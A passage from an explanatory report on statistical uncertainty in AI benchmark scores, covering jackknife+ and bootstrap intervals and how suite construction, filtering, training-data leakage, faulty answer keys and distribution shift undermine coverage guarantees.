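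Kim and colleagues call an ensemble stable if the luck of the resampling has little effect. Formally, each out-of-bag prediction f₋ᵢ(Xᵢ) must lie within ε of its average over all possible draws of the resamples, except with probability at most η. This ensemble stability lets the evaluator fix B in advance. If the interval is widened by 2ε at each end, its coverage is at least

1 − 2α − 4√η

The factor of two remains. To get rid of it, the evaluator also needs stability to removing a data point. If such a removal shifts the fully averaged prediction by more than ε\* with probability at most ν, an interval widened by 2ε + 2ε\* at each end has coverage of at least

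1 − α − 3√η − 4√ν

Averaging guarantees ensemble stability for any algorithm with bounded predictions, but the proven rate is slow. Suppose predictions lie between 0 and 100, ε is 5 points, and the evaluator will accept a 5-point loss of coverage from 4√η. Kim and colleagues' published bound would require about 26 million resamples, though a better choice of one constant in their proof reduces this to about 6,500. Drawing B at random avoids the problem without adding computation, so evaluators have little reason to rely on ensemble stability for the 1 − 2α guarantee. An evaluator who wants 1 − α without any stability assumption can use a minmax version, also with a random B, but Kim and colleagues consider it too conservative to recommend.

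### Bagging stabilises any bounded algorithm

In 2020, stability to removing a data point was still an assumption about the ensemble. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved that bagging supplies it. Let p be the probability that a resample contains a given data point, and suppose that all predictions lie between 0 and 1. With infinitely many resamples, removing a data point shifts the bagged prediction by more than ε for at most a share ν of the data points, as long as

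νε² ≥ (1/(4(n − 1))) × p/(1 − p)

This holds for every data set, every new point and every base algorithm, however erratic. Kim and Barber's limits on black-box tests don't apply here, because the evaluator doesn't need to run such a test.

The theorem holds because the data points' total influence on the average prediction is limited. Predictions between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4 across resamples, and removing a point shifts the average only to the extent that the point's presence explains some of that variance. The presence of one point in a resample is almost uncorrelated with the presence of another, so the shares of variance that different points explain can add up to only slightly more than 100%. If each resample contains half the data, the squared shifts add up to at most about 1/4. No more than about 25 points can therefore each shift the prediction by more than 0.1,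 whether the data set has 50 points or 5,000.

The theorem allows a few very influential points, like the one in the example above. Soloff and colleagues show that this is unavoidable, since removing a single point can cause a shift as large as p.

The simulations tested bagging on logistic regression with 200 features, fitted to 500 data points, and on a decision tree up to 50 levels deep, fitted to another 500. Both algorithms were highly unstable alone, but met the theorem's bound after averaging over 10,000 resamples of half the data. With 1,000 data points, logistic regression was already stable and bagging made little difference.

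### What the theorem guarantees with 300 data points

Take 300 data points and resamples of 150, so that p = 1/2. The condition becomes νε² ≥ 1/1,196. For the plain jackknife, which loses 2√ν of coverage and needs widening by ε, a 90% target gives the following guarantees on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Widening at each end | Share of data points that could shift the prediction by more | Guaranteed coverage |
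|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 33% | None |
| 10 points | 8.4% | 32% |
| 20 points | 2.1% | 61% |
| 50 points | 0.3% | 78% |

None of these is informative. An interval widened by 50 points at each end is at least as long as the whole scale, yet its guaranteed coverage is only 78%. The stability bound for jackknife+ would exceed the 80% guaranteed without assuming stability only if the evaluator widened the interval by more than 231 points at each end. To limit the loss of coverage to 5 percentage points with 5 points of widening, the plain jackknife would need about 160,000 data points and jackknife+ about 2.6 million.

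A sharper theorem of the same kind could shrink the widening by a factor of at most about 1.8, because Soloff and colleagues construct algorithms for which stability fails when νε² is below roughly a third of their bound. Proofs that assume more about the data or the algorithm could shrink it further.

Much smaller resamples do give a useful guarantee. No removal can shift the prediction by more than p, so with resamples of 15 out of 300 data points the shift never exceeds 5 points and ν is zero. If the data are independent draws and the ensemble is large enough for its sampling noise to be negligible, the plain jackknife then has its full 90% coverage after widening by 5 points at each end, and jackknife+ after widening by 10. However, each predictor is fitted to only 15 data points. That may be enough for a rule with one or two coefficients, but a formula with ten would predict poorly,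 and its large residuals would widen the interval much further.

Random forests allow a simpler out-of-bag interval. Wang, Wu and Nettleton (2023), in *Stability of Random Forests and Coverage of Random-Forest Prediction Intervals*, take the forest's own prediction and add and subtract a quantile of its out-of-bag errors. This needs only one forest and no out-of-bag predictions at the new point. Like the plain jackknife, it has a coverage guarantee only if the model is stable. They prove stability using the fact that a regression forest can't predict outside the range of its training outcomes, and they obtain coverage of 1 − α minus terms that vanish in large samples. With 300 points those terms are again too large for the guarantee to be useful, partly because each point appears in 63% of a standard forest's resamples. The proof also covers only forests that average numbers, not forests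 that take a majority vote between "pass" and "fail". But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be crude. In a simulation with 3,000 training points and extremely heavy-tailed outcomes, which the theorem excludes, out-of-bag errors still had nearly the same distribution as errors on new points.

For an evaluator with a few hundred data points, jackknife+-after-bootstrap has a theoretical coverage guarantee of 1 − 2α, and the evidence for coverage near 1 − α is experimental.

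### The bootstrap on leaderboards

Many leaderboards also resample with replacement, but for a different purpose. They usually use the item bootstrap described earlier, also called the percentile bootstrap.

| | Out-of-bag interval | Percentile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Result from each resample | A fitted predictor | A mean score or a ranking |
| Role of the omitted points | They supply the prediction errors | None |
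| Estimand | One new observation | A mean or a rank |
| Guarantee in small samples | At least 1 − 2α for exchangeable data (jackknife+-after-bootstrap) | None |
| Width as data accumulate | Approaches the spread of prediction errors | Shrinks towards zero |

In the running example, the percentile bootstrap gives an interval of about 64% to 76% for population accuracy. An out-of-bag interval from the same resamples, with the share correct as the predictor, includes both pass and fail for the 201st item, as the jackknife+ interval did. The out-of-bag interval's coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the bootstrap interval.

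The percentile bootstrap is justified in large samples because the resampled means vary around the observed mean much as the observed mean varies around the true mean. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a suite of 1,000 tool-use tasks, uses 10,000 resamples and gives 78.2% ± 2.5% as an example. The normal formula gives almost the same width, ±2.6%.

Resampled intervals can mislead when a suite is small. *AstroAgentBench* (2026) has only five space-mission planning cases per family, so it lists all 3,125 possible resamples. If a system scores zero on all five cases, both ends of its interval are zero, but the paper warns that this doesn't establish zero performance on unseen cases. By the Clopper–Pearson method, five zeros are compatible with scoring above zero on up to 52% of unseen cases.

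Anglin prefers to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling. In simulations, this gave acceptable coverage at every sample size and accuracy tested. Adding two of each sometimes lowered coverage to 25% when true accuracy was 90% or more and there were fewer than 50 items, because the extra failures pulled the interval too far down. Ye tested a bootstrap that resampled problems, using it for several quantities other than a plain mean. For some of them, coverage fell to zero in the worst simulated setting.

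Leaderboards can also attach a bootstrap interval to the wrong estimand. *APEX-Agents* (2026) runs each agent eight times on each of 480 tasks, averages the runs for each task, and resamples the tasks. However, it defines its score as the chance of passing a task picked at random from the benchmark itself, which is fixed-suite accuracy. Resampling tasks gives an interval for population accuracy instead.

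*AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests agents on tuning machine-learning systems, is more explicit about what its intervals measure. It resamples tasks within each research category and describes the result as sensitivity to the make-up of the suite, not uncertainty across repeated runs. It ran its commercial agents only once per task. Each result therefore includes some run-to-run noise, which widens the interval, but one run per task is not enough to determine by how much.

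An evaluator can bootstrap a rank in the same way, by ranking the models again on each resample. LMArena, now called Arena, ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. It used to bootstrap its ratings but now computes their confidence intervals from a formula, and it derives a range of ranks from those intervals. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own.

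If every model's interval contains its true rating, every rank range contains the true rank. But with 100 models and exact 95% intervals, about five intervals would miss the true rating on average. This is partly offset because the ranges are calculated using the most extreme ratings for all models at once, so a missed rating need not produce a wrong range. The 95% level of the individual intervals therefore doesn't determine the coverage of the ranges, which could be higher or lower.

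## Where exchangeability fails in a test suite

The guarantees for jackknife+, full conformal prediction and jackknife+-after-bootstrap require exchangeable data, but people who build test suites rarely draw items at random. They collect tasks from a few convenient sources, aim for a certain difficulty, drop tasks that current models already solve, and correct mistakes as users report them. Some of these steps make the items differ from future tasks, and others make one model's score hard to compare with another's.

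### Shuffled items are exchangeable only with one another

An evaluator can make the 200 items in the running example exchangeable by putting them in random order, so that every ordering of the results is equally likely. If the evaluator then hides the last result, the jackknife+ guarantee holds for predicting it from the other 199. This works for any list of items, no matter who chose them or why. But shuffling doesn't extend the guarantee to tasks from outside the suite. If the suite consists of short bug fixes and a user brings a month-long project, that project could not have been any of the 200 items.

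If an evaluator runs the model on 50 items picked at random from a fixed suite of 200, those 50 are exchangeable with the other 150. Because this depends only on the random selection, it holds even if items share passages, have wrong answer keys or appeared in the model's training data. The 50 results therefore support conclusions about the whole suite, but not about tasks outside it. For those tasks, exchangeability depends on how the builders made the suite.

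### A few sources supply most of the tasks

SWE-bench Verified asks models to resolve 500 real issues, mostly bugs, in open-source Python code. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the issues come from only twelve repositories. The web framework Django supplies nearly half of them, and the five largest repositories supply over 80%. As with the passages in the running example, results from the same repository tend to be correlated. An issue from a repository outside these twelve is also not exchangeable with the 500 in the benchmark.

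*RealSWE* (2026) measures this concentration with an effective number of repositories, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of tasks from repository i. This is the number of equal-sized repositories that would give the same concentration. If one repository supplies half the tasks, the effective number can't exceed four, however many other repositories there are.

Filtering tasks can change the mix of sources even when the filtering rule doesn't mention them. *RealSWE* kept 381 of 1,229 tasks from two existing suites, choosing those with sufficiently complete descriptions. Django accounts for 22.5% of the excluded tasks, but no repository accounts for more than 12.3% of those kept. In *VeriSoftBench* (2026), four projects supply 238 of the 500 software-verification proof tasks, and the share of a repository's candidate tasks that survived filtering ranged from 0.2% to 26%.

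Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives a formula for how much such a selection could matter. If the builders exclude a share W of the items, then

lead on all items = (1 − W) × lead on kept items + W × lead on excluded items

*RealSWE* excludes 69% of its tasks (W). Suppose model A leads model B by 4 points on the 381 kept tasks. If A trails B by more than 1.8 points on the excluded tasks, B leads on the full set of 1,229. No error bar computed from the kept tasks can rule this out. A clustered standard error accounts for tasks that share a source, but only if the sources resemble a random draw from all the sources of interest.

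### Builders choose how hard the suite is

A score also depends on the mix of easy and hard items. Human annotators estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 15 minutes to an hour for 52%, one to four hours for 8%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. Brand and Denain attribute the shortage of long tasks partly to the selection rules, which favour small, clearly described bugs.

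Suppose a model passes 90% of the shortest tasks, 70% of the middle group and 30% of the rest (invented figures). Its score is 74% with this mix, but would be 63% if the three groups were equally large. A bootstrap over the 500 tasks keeps roughly the same mix in every resample, so the error bar doesn't reflect this 11-point difference.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026) describes a more deliberate choice of tasks. Leading models all scored too high on the 599 candidate tasks for the builders to tell them apart, so the builders kept only the hardest "worlds", the settings for the tasks. Using scores from three named models, they selected the 11 worlds with the lowest averages on their 16 hardest tasks. The ten hardest worlds became the benchmark, and the builders released ten tasks from the eleventh for development. Because these public tasks come from the easiest of the selected worlds, a developer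 who uses them to predict a benchmark score will probably overestimate it.

### Items that particular models failed

Some builders test candidate items on existing models and reject those the models answer correctly. For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a suite of expert-level academic questions, the builders rejected any question that a leading model could answer at the time, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Scale AI, which helped build the suite, lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 among the models tested.

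A model can fail an item by chance on one attempt and pass it on the next. Suppose a model's success probabilities across items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, and a benchmark builder keeps only the items it fails on one attempt. The model scores 0% on those items by construction, but on a second attempt the same model will pass a third of them on average. Its accuracy on the full pool is 50%, so neither score describes the population the items came from.

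*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a related mistake in measuring progress. A small model seemed to improve after one round of training on problems it had set itself, but its answers had determined which items were in the exam. On a fresh exam of 2,340 programs, the first-round gain failed the preregistered test in every training lineage. The paper attributes most of the apparent gain to selection. Later rounds did improve performance on the fresh exam.

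Items filtered against one model may still be easy for others. The builders of a legal multiple-choice suite wanted questions that a model couldn't answer from the options alone, so they filtered the items until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4% with the question hidden. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items without seeing the questions.

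Filtering therefore makes it unfair to compare models that took part in it with models that didn't. Li proves that a model's own vote can't help it. MMLU-Pro, for example, excludes questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. One model's answer affects whether a question stays only when exactly four of the other seven are right. The question is then kept if the model gets it wrong and removed if the model gets it right. So a model that votes scores no higher on the remaining questions than it would if an outside model had voted in its place.

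Li measured this penalty by applying such rules to stored results with randomly chosen panels. On the coding suite BigCodeBench, a panel member lost 4.07 points when the panel had eight models and 0.39 points when it had 96. On MMLU, the loss was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. The penalty also affected answers that hadn't been part of the vote. When BigCodeBench panels of eight voted on answers from one prompt format, their members lost 1.24 points on another. When half the panel came from one family of models, the family's models outside the panel lost 0.66 points relative to comparable models.

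Rankings changed less than these figures might suggest. Li compared 75 models on all the MMLU questions and on those that MMLU-Pro kept. Of 2,775 pairs, 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets of the same size and subject mix. Most of these changes involved models that scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random subsets. This suggests that filtering mainly distorts the level of scores, the standing of panel members, and the order of models that score near chance.

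### Answers in the training data

If a model has seen a task's solution in training, its result on that task is weak evidence of how it will do on a new one. The leaked task is not exchangeable with future tasks or with tasks in the same suite that didn't leak. Leakage also makes it hard to compare two models trained on different data.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for leakage. For every task, GPT-5 questioned three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Each could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly call for, and GPT-5.2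 recalled it from Django's release notes in its written reasoning. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on this suite, while the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months.

Removing suspicious items only partly solves the problem. In one setting in *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), a detector that wrongly flags 10% of clean items still misses about 14% of leaked ones. Suppose half the items in the running example have leaked, and a model passes all of those but only 60% of the clean ones. Its raw score is 80%. Filtering leaves about 14 leaked and 90 clean items, and the score drops to about 65%, not 60%. This assumes the detector's false alarms are random. If it wrongly flags some kinds of clean items more than others, the remaining items no longer represent the original suite.

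### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure. These errors are more common among the items that strong models fail, so they affect comparisons between top models most. They also make the suite's items differ from future tasks, where users will judge an answer by whether it works.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major problems in 25.7% of them, from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. Some of these flags may be wrong. When they compared the agent's findings with problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently, 58% matched closely and 71% matched at least partly. The true precision is probably higher, because the maintainers' list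 was incomplete. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed how the models ranked.

Error rates depend heavily on which items the auditors inspect. OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That rate can't apply to the whole suite, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, and a faulty test makes failure more likely. But the audit did find 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16% of the suite's 500 tasks are faulty. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated 5% to 10%, after finding 14 invalid tasks among 40 that five leading systems had all failed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had software maintainers review solutions to 27 issues and found one issue for which the automatic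 grader had rejected a valid solution. By the Clopper–Pearson method, one case in 27 is compatible with a rate of up to about 19%, so METR's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's.

Correcting the errors can also introduce selection. Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to review six physics suites for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). On the physics part of HLE, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review, while the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The model answered about 96 questions correctly before the review and 91 after, so the higher percentage comes from the smaller number of questions.

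For this suite and three others, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Removing any 86 questions that a model always fails would raise its score from 47% to 82%, whether or not they were flawed. The reviewers judged the excluded questions flawed, so the original score was probably much too low. But they did not review flawed questions on which the model happened to match the answer key, so the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

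CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, provides stronger evidence. The experts repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, or from about 31 correct answers to 43.

### The same name for different versions

Benchmarks also change after their release. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes 3,000 questions, while the version published in *Nature* a year later has 2,500. Scores in the same column of a table may therefore cover different questions if they date from different times. This matters most when each data point is a model's overall score, because a recent score is then not exchangeable with older ones.

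The research group Epoch AI reports on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that evaluators have used different subsets of the suite's 500 tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and Epoch AI uses 484. Leaving out 16 tasks, as Epoch AI does, could shift a score by at most 3.2 points. In the one case Epoch AI checked, GPT-5 Mini's score changed only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

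A change in the testing software had a larger effect. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools, environments and limits it uses to test models, and scores on the same tasks improved significantly. Epoch AI retested key models, and its main graph now leaves out all earlier results.

### Exchangeable items can still be correlated

Items in a test suite can be exchangeable without being independent, and vice versa. Exchangeability supports a prediction for the next item, while independence lets an average settle near the population mean as items accumulate.

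Suppose a builder picks a single passage at random and writes every item about it. The items are exchangeable with one another and with the next question about the same passage, so the results so far are a good guide to that question. But the average settles at the model's accuracy on this passage, which may be far from its accuracy on passages in general. If a single result has variance σ² and any two correlate at ρ, the design effect for n items from one source gives their average a variance of

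σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a population accuracy of 70% and ρ = 0.2, the average over items from a single passage has a standard deviation of 20.7 points with 200 items and 20.5 points with a million. Adding more items from the same passage therefore barely improves the estimate of population accuracy. The running example gives a more precise estimate because its 200 items come from 20 passages.

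Test items can be independent without being exchangeable with future tasks. Suppose a suite has 100 easy items, which the model passes with probability 95% each, and 100 hard items, which it passes with probability 45% each, all independently. Its average score will be close to 70%. If all future tasks are like the hard items, a forecast of 70% will be 25 points too high, however precisely the evaluator measured the average.

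Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that any infinitely long exchangeable sequence behaves as if its data points were drawn independently from one randomly chosen distribution. For right-or-wrong items, choosing the distribution means choosing a hidden success rate, like the accuracy on the single passage. The correlation between items comes from this shared rate, so it can't be negative. A shuffled list of fixed results is also exchangeable, but its items have a slightly negative correlation, because drawing a correct answer leaves fewer correct answers in the pool. The list therefore can't be part of an infinite exchangeable sequence.

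### How much subject variation widens an MMLU interval

Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, applied this idea to MMLU. They tested six open models on all 14,042 questions, which cover 57 subjects in four domains. They studied the average of the 57 subject accuracies, which counts each subject equally.

Their method separates two sources of uncertainty. Even with fixed success rates in each subject, the model might do better or worse on the particular questions asked. The success rates also vary from subject to subject, and another set of subjects would have a different average. If S is the score and μ its expected value, their bound is

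P(|S − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2V))

where V is the sum of a question part and a subject part. The question part is (1/(4K²)) Σ 1/mₖ, where K is the number of subjects and mₖ the number of questions in subject k. The subject part is (1/K²) Σ sₖ², where sₖ² limits how widely success rates vary within the subject's domain. More questions per subject would shrink only the question part, while the subject part shrinks only with more subjects. Setting the bound to 5% gives the 95% half-widths in the last column below.

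| Model | Average over subjects | Range across subjects | Half-width if all questions are independent | Half-width with subject variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.5% | 24.6–64.6% | 0.82 points | 3.29 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 22.1–81.2% | 0.83 points | 4.79 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5% | 26.5–87.2% | 0.82 points | 5.20 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 33.6–82.9% | 0.82 points | 4.01 points |
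| Gemma 2 9B | 72.5% | 39.0–95.3% | 0.75 points | 5.26 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4% | 45.0–93.8% | 0.72 points | 4.70 points |

The intervals with subject variation are four to seven times as wide as those for independent questions. Part of the difference comes from the bound, which multiplies √V by 2.72, whereas the normal approximation multiplies the standard error by 1.96. A simpler calculation treats the 57 subject accuracies as independent data points and applies the normal formula. Its half-widths range from 2.5 to 4.4 points, still roughly three to five times those for independent questions.

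The wider interval is for population accuracy and treats the 57 subjects as a sample from a larger population. Fixed-suite accuracy needs no interval here because the researchers tested every question and took each model's most probable option as its answer, so the score does not vary between runs.

The calculation also assumes that subjects' success rates within a domain behave like independent draws from one distribution, and that the questions in a subject are independent given its success rate. Lin and colleagues treat the four domains as fixed, because four are too few to estimate how domains vary. They also assume that success rates within a domain follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which gives sₖ² = 1/(4(a + b + 1)). They fit a and b to an average of about 14 subjects per domain and then treat them as known, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty in that fit.

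To check these assumptions, Lin and colleagues split each subject's questions into two random halves 500 times and compared the subject accuracies in the two halves. The average correlation was between 0.66 and 0.95 for every model and domain, so the differences between subjects are stable and not just noise in the questions. A strongly negative correlation would have been evidence against the model. But positive correlations don't prove exchangeability, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, and no test on a single finite benchmark could. For example, subjects that someone picked by hand for their difficulty would pass the same check.

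A comparison of which subjects were relatively easy or hard for the six models showed that the four domains are coarse categories. For example, college biology and college mathematics both count as STEM but may require different skills.

### Random subsets of a fixed suite

The subject problem disappears when the evaluator wants only to estimate the full MMLU score from a random subset of its questions. The estimation error is the subset's average minus the average of all the questions. A hidden factor that raises every success rate raises both averages equally and cancels out. With N questions in total and n in the subset, Lin and colleagues prove that the error is at most

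√((N − n)/(2nN) × log(2/α))

with probability at least 1 − α. The table compares this 95% guarantee with the errors they observed.

| Questions in the subset | Guaranteed 95% limit | Observed 95% error, average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.51 points | 5.85 points |
| 1,000 | 4.14 points | 2.86 points |
| 5,000 | 1.54 points | 1.06 points |
| 10,000 | 0.73 points | 0.50 points |

The guarantee is conservative. For every model and subset size, at most 0.7% of random subsets had an error above the limit, although the theorem allows up to 5%.

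Lin and colleagues prove their theorem for infinitely exchangeable items, but an evaluator who draws the subset at random doesn't need that assumption. They cite an inequality that Robert Serfling proved in 1974 for draws without replacement from any fixed list of bounded values. For 250 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, Serfling's inequality also gives a limit of 8.5 points. It holds even if the items are correlated, hand-picked or mislabelled, because the only randomness is in the evaluator's draw.

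Small suites have weaker guarantees. For 50 random items from the running example's 200, Serfling's inequality gives a limit of 16.7 points, while the normal approximation gives about 11. Lin and colleagues note that the same approach works for the gap between two models' scores. Each item's difference can range from −1 to 1, so the guaranteed limit doubles, to 17 points for 250 MMLU questions.

### Subsets that someone chose

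Builders of reduced suites often study how earlier models did on each item and choose a small set intended to reproduce the full results. These sets aren't random draws, so the guarantee for random subsets doesn't apply to them, and their reliability has to be shown by experiment.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, compared random sampling with four other methods of selecting test items, using the results of 366 models on MMLU and 470 on three other suites. They split the models at random, used up to 300 of the models to choose items, and tested the reduced suites on the rest. They measured the smallest accuracy gap on the full suite at which the reduced suite ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time.

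Selection helps most when the reduced suite is tiny. With ten MMLU questions, random sampling could reliably rank only models at least 20 points apart. tinyBenchmarks, which chooses items using a statistical model of item difficulty and model ability, reduced that minimum gap to 12.5 points. The best method, Anchor Points, groups items on which the earlier models' confidence varied similarly and keeps one from each group. But with ten questions, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, or less than 6 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of reasoning tasks.

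The advantage mostly disappears at around 250 items, where random sampling is competitive and every method can detect gaps of 2 points or less. With 1,000 items, Anchor Points was the worst method. At that size, 47% of its groups on MMLU-Pro contained a single item, while the largest tenth contained half of all the items. Yauney and colleagues suggest that Anchor Points did worst because its chosen items represent very different numbers of other items.

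Similar models are the hardest to rank. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs differed by at most 5 points on MMLU-Pro. No reduced suite of 25 questions could reliably rank those pairs.

Yauney and colleagues also tested whether the chosen items were overfitted to the suite by selecting items from one half of each benchmark and predicting rankings on the other. Reliability was almost the same when they chose items from the whole benchmark, and modestly worse when they chose them separately within each subject. But they split both the items and the models at random, so the held-out ones were exchangeable with those used for selection. The test therefore gives less assurance for new tasks, or for a later model that fails on different items.

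SWE-bench Verified Mini contains 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. According to *SWE-Replay* (2026), it has approximately the same distribution of performance and difficulty as the full suite. If the 50 tasks were drawn at random, Serfling's inequality would guarantee any model, including one released later, at least a 95% chance of scoring within about 18 points of its score on the full suite. A subset chosen to match earlier results may well be more accurate for models similar to those already tested, but that guarantee doesn't apply to it.

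## How much coverage is lost without exchangeability, and what repairs cost

A suite that isn't exchangeable with future tasks can still give useful prediction intervals if their coverage doesn't fall far below the target. This shortfall is called the coverage gap. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022), Barber, Candès and colleagues, who also introduced jackknife+, derived a limit on the gap that holds for any data. The limit depends on how much the data's distribution would change if the new point were swapped with an old one.

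### The coverage-gap theorem

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no possible values in common. If a model passes 70% of old items and 60% of new ones, the distance between the distributions of an old result and a new one is 0.1.

Consider split conformal prediction with n old residuals and a new point. For each old point i, imagine swapping it with the new point, and let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the list of n + 1 residuals before and after the swap. Then

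coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1)

For exchangeable data every dᵢ is 0, and the usual guarantee of 1 − α returns. The proof has four steps.

1. **Count the large residuals.** The interval misses only if the new point's residual is among the largest of all n + 1, where "largest" means the top share α. At most α(n + 1) points can be in this group.
2. **Move the new point.** Swapping the new point with point i changes its position in the list but not its residual. The chance that the interval misses is therefore at most the chance that position i holds a large residual after the swap.
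3. **Undo the swap.** By the definition of total variation distance, this chance differs by at most dᵢ from the chance that position i holds a large residual in the original list.
4. **Average over positions.** In the original list, the chances for all n + 1 positions average at most α. The distances average (d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1), because the new point's own position adds nothing.

Only the last step of the tournament proof for jackknife+ uses exchangeability, and the same swapping argument can replace that step. The distances are then between whole tables of leave-two-out residuals, and their average is subtracted from 1 − 2α instead of 1 − α.

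Since the theorem's bound depends on the effect of one swap at a time, it can be useful even when the data are far from exchangeable. Barber and colleagues give an example in which success probabilities alternate along the list, say between 51% and 49%. A long enough list with this pattern is easy to distinguish from any exchangeable sequence, but a single swap is hard to detect, so coverage falls by at most 4 points.

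The distances also compare residuals rather than the items themselves. Programming tasks in a new language can look very different from the old tasks, but if the evaluator can predict the model's scores equally well on both, swapping a new task with an old one may leave the distribution of the residuals unchanged.

### A worked example with 200 items

Suppose the 200 items in the running example have graded scores from 0 to 100, so that an interval can exclude some outcomes. Assume for now that the items are independent. Assume also that each old item's joint distribution of features and score is at a total variation distance of 0.1 from the new item's.

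Two distributions at distance 0.1 can be paired so that their draws are identical 90% of the time. A swap involves two positions and changes nothing if the draws match in both, which happens with probability 0.9² = 0.81, so each dᵢ is at most 0.19 (2d − d² for a general distance d). Averaging over 201 positions gives a maximum loss of 18.9 points.

| Distance of each old item from the new one | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed coverage, split conformal (90% target) | Guaranteed coverage, jackknife+ (90% target) |
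|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0 points | 88.0% | 78.0% |
| 0.05 | 9.7 points | 80.3% | 70.3% |
| 0.10 | 18.9 points | 71.1% | 61.1% |
| 0.20 | 35.8 points | 54.2% | 44.2% |

These losses are upper bounds, so the actual loss may be smaller. If the new items are easier to predict than the old ones, coverage will be above 90%. Barber and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, an evaluator can't know in advance whether coverage will rise or fall.

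For split conformal prediction, Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, prove a tighter upper bound on the coverage loss. If the residuals are independent and continuous, and the old ones share one distribution, the loss is at most the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between old and new residuals. This distance is the largest gap between two distributions in the probability of a value at or below any given point, and it never exceeds the total variation distance. It suffices because the interval misses only when the new error exceeds a cutoff. In the example the distance is at most 10 points, so coverage is at least 80%. Coverage falls to 80% if the tenth of new items that would have had the smallest errors instead have errors larger than any in the suite. The result doesn't apply to jackknife+, because its residuals come from overlapping fits and so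 are not independent.

Paul and Kuchibhotla also show how loose the total variation bound can be when old items differ from one another. Suppose the old residuals are fixed numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the new residual is drawn uniformly from that range. Each old residual is then at total variation distance 1 from the new one, so the coverage-gap theorem guarantees nothing. But with 200 old residuals, the cutoff for a 90% interval is the 181st smallest, 0.9025, so coverage is 90.25%. Hand-picked items can behave like this, because together they may match the population even though none is a random draw.

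A different bound applies when each old item has an independent chance ε of being bad, because it leaked or has a wrong answer key, and is otherwise drawn from the same population as the new, clean item. Barber and colleagues prove that the miss rate is then at most α/(1 − ε) for conformal prediction and 2α/(1 − ε) for jackknife+. With α and ε both 10%, guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 88.9% for conformal prediction and from 80% to 77.8% for jackknife+. The loss is larger when the new tasks are the problem. If 10% of them are of a kind that the suite lacks, and their errors are always too large for the interval, 90% coverage falls to about 81%.

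### The gap can't be measured on a small suite

Each dᵢ is a distance between probability distributions, and one suite provides only one draw of the residual list. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) notes that the gap can't be calculated until the new outcome is known, and that estimating it takes a lot of work because each swap has its own distance. Estimating it from features alone requires assuming that the relationship between features and outcomes hasn't changed.

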